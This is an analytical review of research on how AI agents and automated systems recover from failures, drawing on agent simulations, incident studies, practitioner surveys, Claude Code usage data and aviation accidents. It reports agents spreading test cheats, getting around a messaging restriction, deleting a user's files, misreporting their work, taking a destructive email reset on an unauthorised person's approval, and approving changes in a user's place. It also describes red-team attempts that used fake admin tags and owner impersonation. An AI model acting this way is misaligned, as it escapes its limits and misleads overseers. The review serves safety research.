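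Small risks add up over repeated updates. If an agent updates every night and each update independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving safety, the chance that every update in a year does so is about 69%. The results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chance per update could be far lower than 99.9% when an agent chooses its lessons by whether they helped with a task. These results don't refute the design from Sun and colleagues, which would also test updates for safety, but Sun and colleagues offer no experiments showing that this testing would be good enough.

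They do expect some failures. When the system crosses a serious limit, it should halt, return to trusted earlier versions of its parts, and establish a new verified starting point before it learns anything more. This is probably a better repair than deleting one bad memory, since restoring an old copy of the whole agent also removes the scripts and summaries that came from that memory. But it also discards useful lessons from the same period and doesn't remove what other agents have copied. It also requires somebody to notice the failure, and the apparently successful reporting agent might show no sign of one for months.

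A more cautious company could let the agent propose lessons without adopting them. Staff would then test a batch of lessons together with the existing memory, as they would test a new version of other software. The agent would adapt more slowly, but the company would know which version of the agent it had tested.

### From simulated groups to deployed ones

Simulations are better at showing why a behavior spreads than how often it will. Vaid could show agents the same cheat and change only its label, which is hardly possible in ordinary work. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the results can't be used to estimate how often agents would cheat in a company whose tests are usually right.

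Small details of a simulation can also change the results. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A study that used only the experimenters' cheats would have made cheating seem much less likely to spread.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more in their behavior than its simulated ones, because they will have different histories and developers. That should make identical mistakes less common, though Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would. Some of its simulations also draw on real use. For example, the experiment with three programming languages was based on behavior Anthropic had seen in deployment.

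Evidence from deployed agents has the opposite weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which bad behavior seems to have spread through a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop other agents from copying them. A company with many agents could test this, and combine the two kinds of evidence, by hiding rejected work from a random half of its teams and comparing how often each half cheats on its ordinary tasks.

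## Field studies and surveys: how people and agents handle disruptions at work

Long before companies had agents, researchers watched engineers deal with failures in the kind of software that agents now help run. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to review three such failures. The group, the SNAFUcatchers consortium, named its report *Winter storm STELLA* after the snowstorm that stranded some of them there.

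### What engineers do when software surprises them

In one case, a change meant for a single test server caused an automatic updater to install a new version of the Apache web server on several hundred machines. The new version wouldn't start. The updater worked in stages, so the site lost servers gradually, and while the team looked for the cause, they had to judge how many more the site could lose. The site survived because the updater was broken on a few servers, which still had the old version.

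In another case, a service that builds and tests software stopped responding. The engineers deleted stuck machines and restarted the service, which seemed to work until the problem returned. They tried the same steps again, with the same result. Then they noticed errors involving a message server hosted by an outside company. The company said the server was fine, but the engineers moved to a new one anyway, and the service recovered. People also retry fixes that have failed, and these engineers stopped doing so by changing their diagnosis.

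In the remaining case, even simple commands took minutes to run because a program that recorded every command was waiting for a jammed logging system. Each command the engineers typed to investigate made the jam worse.

SNAFUcatchers found that the engineers knew only parts of their systems, and that every team ran into a connection it had not known about. The engineers formed explanations quickly, tested them and dropped the ones that failed. Before applying a fix, they considered what else it might break, and they considered it much riskier to act when they didn't know the cause. They gave up less important goals to protect more important ones.

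People often helped without being called in. Some experts joined because they saw colleagues in trouble, while other people kept away to avoid interrupting. Sometimes people stood by for the next incident because the usual staff were busy with the current one. But each newcomer took up time, since somebody had to explain what had happened and what the team had already tried. In the experiments on blocked tasks, about a third of the agents' tickets left out some of this information.

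The companies chose these cases themselves, and the engineers contained all three. So the report can't show that quick hypotheses and careful risk-taking lead to success, because engineers who fail may do the same things. But the Ohio State researchers had also spent weeks watching work at the companies, which gives their account more weight than the three presentations alone would.

### Lending out experts

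In *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response*, Cook and Long (2021) describe a company where each development team had its own engineer on call. This arrangement broke down when several difficult incidents overlapped, so eight experienced engineers and managers set up a support group. They took turns being on call for a week, and anyone in the company could summon the person on duty. That person usually followed every incident in progress so that they would know its history if called.

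Responders were bad at calling the support engineer, some because they were absorbed in the problem and others because they were too sure they could solve it alone. A member of the group therefore wrote a program that paged the engineer automatically when an incident had lasted long enough or somebody had declared it severe. People, like software agents, can evidently persist too long. The paging program resembles the monitor that reminded Qwen3-Coder to consider asking for help, but it did not leave the decision to the responder.

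The extra capacity came from the support engineers' own teams, which kept the same workload and got less done, according to *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (2021), which Cook and Long wrote with John Allspaw. As volunteers dropped out, those who remained were on call more often. The company eventually offered training, financial incentives and fixed terms to attract replacements.

The article reports that the company resolved some incidents faster and that responders felt less anxious, but it gives no figures. One company's experience is also weak support for Woods's general claim that every unit needs its neighbors. The case is more useful for identifying which incidents suit this way of sharing experts, namely those that are neither too rare nor too frequent and that last from minutes to hours. The limit on frequency matters for agents, because one that asked for help 200 times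 a night would soon exhaust the experts.

### What to look for in an agent

In 2017, the consortium's members had mixed results with chat software meant to help during incidents. People disagree about whether today's agents make good first responders, but the two studies at least suggest what to compare.

| What the engineers did | What an agent's record could show |
|---|---|
| Dropped a diagnosis that didn't fit | Whether it tests a new explanation or only tries another fix |
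| Took more care when the cause was unknown | Whether it avoids irreversible changes after an unexplained error |
| Gave up a lesser goal | Whether it delivers a late or partial result instead of crossing a limit |
| Called for help, or had a program do it | How long it continues once it has evidence that it is stuck |
| Explained the history to newcomers | Whether the next person can tell what it changed |

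The engineers' knowledge of one another is harder to find in a log. They knew who was good at what, so they could coordinate in a few words. They could also ask a colleague about things nobody had written down.

### What people who build agents report

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organizations. One interviewee said that when the code doesn't explain a decision, a person can ask the developer who made it, but the model has no way to do so.

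The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies. The researchers sorted what they heard into themes, turned the main ones into statements, and had 80 builders rate the statements in a survey.

Some interviewees described agents that treated safeguards as obstacles. In one production system, an agent spent nearly an hour getting around a restriction on sending messages. In another account, a large group of agents lost their instructions when their contexts overflowed, and then deleted a user's files. A third interviewee said that teams know the danger but leave safeguards out for efficiency. These stories match what agents did in experiments when tasks were blocked or limits were no longer in their history. But each story comes from one person, and nobody counted how often agents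 met a restriction and respected it.

The survey asked how effective various practices were. These are the ones that bear most directly on recovery and control:

| Practice | Share who rated it effective |
|---|---|
| Write recurring project knowledge down as reusable skills | 83.8% |
| Have the agent pause and ask a person when knowledge is missing | 83.5% |
| Enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt | 80.8% |
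| Decide how to check the result before assigning the task | 75% |
| Separate lasting parts of the harness from patches for a model's current weaknesses | 67.9% |
| Hand code that people no longer understand back to an agent for repair | 53.9% |

The builders seem to want both escalation and enforced limits, and they have much less faith in relying on agents alone to repair a system. The first three rows, though, differ by just two or three people. The row on enforced limits also combines intercepting tool calls, restricting access, isolating the agent and requiring human approval, so we can't tell from it which of these the builders trust.

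Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that builders may give optimistic accounts of their own products, and tried to counter this by asking for concrete failures. Another weakness of the survey is that respondents judged whether a sensible-sounding practice works, and few would say that asking a human is a bad idea. The experiments with gates and help tools are better evidence of effects.

### How far agents go before a person steps in

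Many deployed agents have little room to improvise. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of the 60 who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed set out the sequence of tasks in advance and let the agent work only within each task. One agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval by checking coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in live systems but can only write a report for an engineer, who makes any changes. Only one team let its agent explore without restrictions, and it kept that agent in an isolated environment.

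These teams ranked reliability as their top development problem and mostly addressed it by limiting what the agent could do, which is closer to Leveson's approach than to Hollnagel's. The findings don't show that the limits made the agents reliable, because the researchers recruited teams through their own professional networks and looked for working systems, so companies that imposed the same limits and failed are missing. No one counted the tasks that an agent could have completed if it had been allowed a few more steps. The data end in November 2025, and Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates.

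Requiring approval for an agent's actions also does not ensure that a company can recover when something goes wrong. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, for a summit run by theCUBE. Of the 19 with agents in production, none let them take high-risk actions without a person. Only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI, and 11 admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across systems. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share that had rehearsed could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%, so the survey does little more than justify asking more companies.

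### Who asks and who interrupts

Coding agents get more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, its coding agent. The median turn, from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch for problems.

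Rasmussen's model offers a more worrying explanation for the first trend, which is that people could be dropping a check because nothing has gone wrong lately. The rise in interruptions is evidence against this, but it isn't conclusive, since experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Finally, users can only interrupt the agent to stop a problem if they notice it in time.

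Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were requests for missing credentials or access. This figure doesn't measure how often Claude Code found credentials by itself and carried on.

An outside team, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), got a different result in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in roughly 4.5%. Users also objected after about 46% of the agent's turns, so they interrupted or objected about half the time.

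The two studies may differ in what they count as a question. Anthropic's list of stops includes presenting a choice of approaches and gathering test results, which another researcher might not count as asking for clarification. Their users also differ, since the published logs come from early adopters working on public projects. Anthropic has far more sessions, but it had Claude classify them and, for privacy reasons, could not read the conversations. Other researchers can check the published logs, which is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's more flattering result alone.

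### Who repairs the damage

Despite the frequent objections, a language model judging the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100 for success. Many sessions evidently succeed with a person correcting the agent along the way, so recording them only as "completed" leaves out much of the human work.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied those corrections in 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a problem. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and misreported its own work in 23%. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user.

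Tang and colleagues give good evidence about the failures that reach people, but almost none about the ones agents repair on their own. An agent that breaks a program and fixes it before the developer objects produces no episode, and a problem can also disappear without anyone mentioning it in the chat. The method therefore can't show that agents almost never correct themselves.

Another study of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring recovery. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Novices got about five actions per message and experts about 12. The average is close to the ten-step limit in the survey of deployed systems, but that limit reflects a designer's decision about when a person steps in, whereas the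 Claude Code figure counts what the agent does before it finishes its turn.

Some sessions ran into trouble, meaning failed tests, errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Of these, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests. At least partial success came in 60% of novices' troubled sessions and about 80% of experts'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

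These figures compare similar kinds of work and suggest that recovery depends on the person as well as the agent, much as Woods would expect of joint activity. But Claude judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user who gives precise instructions and confirms that the result is right could score higher on both. Anthropic did not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards.

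### Recording ordinary successes

A Safety-II study would start with a random sample of sessions in which nobody complained. Researchers would find each point where the agent got a result it had not planned for, then record what it changed, what information it had at the time, whether the workaround was permitted, how much extra work it took and what lasting effects it had. With enough cases, they could calculate how often a given kind of workaround ends well, a figure critics of Safety-II have long asked for.

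Much of the raw data already exists. SWE-chat contains 2 million tool calls with their results, so researchers can see work-as-done in great detail. However, Baumann and colleagues found that agents typically rewrite their own code after a user objects, so what looks like self-correction in the logs may be a response to the user. The logs also can't record corrections that a developer made silently in another window, and they rarely include what the company would have allowed.

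Some researchers compare recoveries that work with ones that don't. For *Wink* (2026), four people read records of coding agents that had received a corrective instruction after going wrong. Among those that did not recover, 37% had ignored the instruction and 22% had ended the task too early. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that a recovery attempt lasting much longer than a typical successful one is a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. Agents that could not recover also commonly reported a success they had not achieved. Both studies start after an agent has gone wrong, so neither covers the small adjustments that keep agents from going wrong. Research on people who use AI has a similar gap. It mainly measures task performance and reliance, according to *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025).

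Most of this research doesn't cover agents like the nightly reporting agent, which works with nobody watching. Anthropic's study of expertise excluded non-interactive use, although that is a substantial share of activity. Its data on other firms' agents consist of single tool calls, which the company can't reliably link into sessions. The firm that runs the reporting agent has the whole record, so somebody there could compare a random sample of its successful runs with a list of what the agent was allowed to use.

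## Incident reports: when automatic compensation helped and when it harmed

Most companies look closely at an agent's record only after something has gone wrong. Aviation investigators have far more practice at this, because aircraft carried fault-correcting software long before language models existed. In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues (2025) reviewed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents and traced how the automation got out of step with the crew and with what the aircraft was doing.

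Woods lists their findings in the slides on AI agents. All six main findings concern trouble that automation caused or made worse. The list doesn't name the flights or give the number of cases behind each finding, so it is better evidence of how compensation can go wrong than of how often it does.

### An autopilot at its limit

According to one finding, an automated system that compensates for another's misbehavior can put an aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder for the crew to recover from. Something similar happened on a China Airlines flight in 1985 after an engine failed. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, includes the accident in an analysis.

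The Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine lost power. The other engines pulled the nose to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left. The autopilot was also holding a constant altitude, so with less thrust the aircraft slowed down. Because the controls have less effect at low speed, the autopilot had to keep turning the wheel further.

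Meanwhile the crew were trying to restart the engine. The wings were level and the altitude was steady, so the flight seemed to be under control. The signs of trouble were the falling speed and the angle of the control wheel, which showed how much the autopilot was compensating.

Eventually the autopilot reached its limit and the right wing began to drop. The captain disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose and regain speed, but this also removed the correction that had kept the aircraft from rolling. It rolled over to the right, dived into cloud and fell about 30,000 feet before the captain regained control. Everyone on board survived.

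This was a case of decompensation, but the autopilot helped at first by giving the crew a few minutes to work on the engine. It would have helped more if it had warned them that it was nearing the limit of what it could correct. For an agent, the number of attempts per task corresponds to the wheel angle.

J. Paul Reed, who manages incident response at the financial company Chime, draws a similar comparison with cloud software in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk at QCon San Francisco. When one service gets busy, an automatic system may add computers to it without accounting for the services it depends on, which then get more requests than they can handle.

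### When the safeguards fail too

Rayo and colleagues also found that systems meant to contain a failure can themselves fail. If a warning system misses a fault, the crew may take its silence as a sign that all is well and look for the problem elsewhere. If it gives a false alarm, they may take an action that would be right in a real emergency but is dangerous in normal flight.

Links between systems also caused trouble. In some cases the automation was so complex that nobody could see that two supposedly independent systems relied on the same thing. Suppose an aircraft has two navigation computers, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. But if both get their data from a unit that fails on one flight in 10,000, the crew loses both about a hundred times as often.

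In a pilot's report described by the public radio station KUNC (2011), two redundant systems failed, the navigation screens froze, and the crew found their way to an airport with a rudimentary compass. The nightly reporting agent could similarly lose its backup if the sales database and the read-only copy used the same login service. An outage of that service would cut off both permitted sources at once and leave the accounting server as the only working source.

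The crews in the eighteen cases often had to reconfigure the automation to resolve the trouble, for example by turning parts of it off. This was difficult because they couldn't always tell which system controlled what, and because control sometimes returned to them late and all at once, as it did on the 747. Woods takes this as a reason to design for such handovers. The cases also show that people still mattered in these aircraft, although a set of eighteen abnormal flights would contain few cases where the automation handled a fault without the crew.

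Geuther and Ancel, at NASA, studied more than 400 voluntary incident reports from 2015 in which things had turned out well, to learn which "safety nets" had prevented an accident. A safety net is a last line of defense, such as an alarm that prompts a crew to pull up before they hit the ground. Hollnagel would approve of studying good outcomes, though each of these incidents still began with something going wrong.

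### An agent that broke its own email

There are fewer detailed reports about agents, so Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set out to produce some in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access on isolated machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

Chris Wendler's agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5. Natalie Shapira, who had no authority over Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash later revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, and Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered weaker measures. When she kept pressing, it looked for other ways and found that it could reset its entire email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira approved, Ash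 checked with her again, she approved again, and Ash reset the setup.

The reset deleted only the email setup on Ash's own machine. Ash could no longer use its email, which had taken a long time to get working, and Wendler had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message with the password was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash could have suggested that Shapira change the password instead.

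Like the reporting agent on the night of the timeout, Ash found that the normal method was unavailable and used a more drastic one, though it asked a person first. But Shapira had authority only over her own secret, and the email account was Wendler's. Requiring human approval before destructive actions would not have prevented this unless the harness also checked who gave the approval. Ash also needed to check the mailbox afterwards, which would have shown that the reset had not worked.

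The same agent was hard to manipulate in other ways. A researcher tried to make an agent spread malicious instructions to other agents and give out forbidden technical advice. He hid commands in encoded text and in a picture, and he typed fake settings meant to turn off the safety rules and fake tags meant to give him administrator rights. The agent refused every time, including on more than 14 variations of the fake tags. Shapira (2026) identifies this agent as Ash on the study's website.

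These attempts looked like attacks, and a language model has probably read about many similar ones, whereas a request to protect somebody's password looks like a good cause. Ash's refusals are therefore weak evidence that it could judge whether a drastic step was proportionate to its purpose. It also failed to resist some attacks. According to the website, Ash accepted a stranger as its owner in a new chat channel after the stranger copied Wendler's display name. It also gave in to another researcher's emotional pressure after refusing at least a dozen times.

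Some of the improvisation in the study went well. An agent named Doug taught another, Mira, to download research papers. When Mira tried it, she got a file of only 1.9 kilobytes. She noticed that it was suspiciously small and found that it contained a test meant to keep out automated visitors. Doug suggested a second address on the same archive, and it worked. Mira had caught a silent failure, which agents in experiments often miss. But the archive was blocking some automated downloads on purpose, so this was a good recovery only if the archive allowed them at the second address. The agents did not discuss that in their published exchange.

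Another agent set up an email service over several hours by comparing providers and by finding and correcting its own wrong assumptions. But Shapira and colleagues say agents usually got stuck during setup and needed a person's help.

### Agents on call

When a website goes down at night, an automatic alert usually wakes an engineer. Boris Tane argues in the blog post *On-Call is Now Theatre* that the alert should go to an agent instead. The agent would sort the alerts, investigate, and fix what it could. It would page a person only for new kinds of problem, and would hand over the evidence it had collected. Tane doesn't expect most teams to do this. The proposal may still be a good one, but customers should want independent evidence, because Tane has started a company based on the idea and stands to gain from persuading them.

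Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts a good part of this. He expects some teams to let agents handle outages, and he expects the agents to fix many of them. To do this, agents need permission to change live systems without asking. His prediction is about what they will do with that permission in an outage too hard for them.

Tane assumes that the agent will recognize such an outage and page someone. Hochstein thinks it may attempt a repair, make things worse and try again. People who join then face a problem that was too difficult for the agent, plus the effects of its attempted repairs. They may also have to counteract repairs it is still attempting. Something like this happened in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which Hochstein mentions as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly. Software acting on false readings from one sensor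 repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Ashby's law implies that an agent that can handle many kinds of trouble must be complex, and Hochstein expects agents to become even harder to reason about as models improve. Engineers can predict a human colleague fairly well, partly because a company would not keep one who behaved unpredictably. As a warning, Hochstein cites a talk in which OpenAI described AI agents pursuing their goals in unexpected ways, causing security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

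He presents the outage as a prediction, and whether it comes true depends a good deal on how reliably agents stop when they are stuck. Tane's plan looks reasonable with a model that almost always asks for help when blocked and reckless with one that seldom does. The experiments with blocked programming tasks included both kinds of model. The agents in those experiments also worked on test programs, where a failed attempt did not take down anything else.

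The time lost to failed repairs also matters. Suppose a company has 100 outages a month. Engineers spend half an hour on each of the 90 routine ones and four hours on each of the 10 hard ones, or 85 hours in total. An agent then takes over and fixes all the routine outages but none of the hard ones.

| Effect of the agent's failed repairs on a hard outage | Engineers' hours a month |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
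| Takes twice as long to fix | 80 |
| Takes three times as long to fix | 120 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent that succeeds in 90% of cases can still leave engineers with more work. Even in the middle row, where the engineers save five hours, customers face ten outages that last eight hours each instead of four hours. The engineers also lose the practice they got from routine outages. Reed traces this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that people lose manual skills they no longer use, although they need those skills most when the automation fails.

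### Reed's cases

Reed offers some evidence about the consequences of failed repairs. His cases come from a community of engineers who share incident stories, and he did not work on all of them.

In one case, a company was moving a service between two programming languages, from Java to Go, and was running both versions. The Go version did not handle an unusual case and left some data unlabeled. The responders asked an AI system to translate the missing piece of Java, a task Reed would have expected it to do well. It wrote the code without tests because nobody had asked for any. The responders could not review the code properly because they didn't know Go, and whoever wrote the service had left long before.

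The new code caused a second incident. The team deployed the service two or three times and spent days cleaning up. Reed thinks the AI's code made the incident two to three times as long, though he says he can't prove what would have happened without it. If he is right, this company falls between the last two rows of the table. But the responders chose to use the AI and deploy its code, so the case shows people relying on a repair they couldn't check, rather than an agent acting alone. Reed believes the person coordinating the response would have looked for someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned using AI.

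In another case, a user asked Claude to add a translated phrase to a program and to confirm before making the change. Claude gave the job to a second agent, then approved the finished change in the user's place, which led to an incident. No fault or blocked route had forced Claude to improvise. As with Ash, an approval step took place, but the wrong party gave the approval.

A third case did less harm. During an incident, an AI assistant joined a chat channel uninvited to report that two people were away and would be back soon, which the people there already knew. The message took some of the responders' attention when they had little to spare.

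Reed, who doesn't oppose AI, also describes a study of nurses, co-authored by Woods, that bears on Tane's idea of handing over evidence. The nurses did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. An engineer who gets a wrong diagnosis from an agent may therefore be worse off than one who gets only the alert. Reed interprets the results as showing that people coped better with bad AI when it gave them an explanation but no recommendation. An agent could similarly report what it had seen and done, and leave the diagnosis to the engineer.

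A company could also let the agent investigate but not repair, as in one deployed system surveyed by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues. The agent could still mislead the engineer, but it could not change the system the engineer has to understand. The company would lose the automatic repairs that make Tane's idea attractive, though it could keep some of them by allowing only easily reversed actions and giving engineers a switch in the harness that stops the agent at once.

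### Reports without rates

We can't tell from these cases how often automatic compensation fails. Twelve reports of agents making an outage worse could come from 24 attempted repairs or from 12,000. Ale and colleagues raised this denominator problem against Safety-II, but it applies equally to using incidents to show that agents are dangerous.

Aviation has better records, but its incident alerts still can't be used to measure how common automation errors are. The KUNC report explains that NASA collects pilots' accounts through a voluntary system and sends out an alert only when officials consider a problem serious. A study group that advised US regulators examined thousands of normal flights and hundreds with incidents or accidents, and found errors in manual flying on one in four of the normal flights. Many flights with such errors therefore land safely, so an investigator who finds one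 in an accident has not necessarily found the cause.

Changes in error rates over time are just as hard to interpret. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how the recorded rate of air traffic controllers' errors near airports almost doubled from 2008 to 2011. During those years the US aviation authority changed how it collected reports, and it believed that removing controllers' names from the database had encouraged people to report. Nobody could tell how much of the increase came from more errors and how much from more reporting. A company that makes it easier to report problems with its agents can expect the same effect, and may look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't ask for reports.

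Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, and one example is enough to show that. They say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They also did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, so a reader who sees only the successful attempt would overestimate how easy the agents were to fool.

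The paper and its website count good and bad outcomes differently. The paper presents eleven main case studies and five in which the agents did not fail as the researchers had expected. The website divides the same sixteen into ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behavior, because it counts Doug's lesson to Mira as a success. One of the six is doubtful. Doug and Mira correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the chat account that the impostor was supposed to control, a method that would have failed if the email had been true.

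Rescues that work early are the least likely to be reported. If the captain of the 747 had lowered the nose a few minutes sooner, the autopilot's correction would have given the crew enough time to deal with the engine, and few people outside the airline would have heard of the flight.
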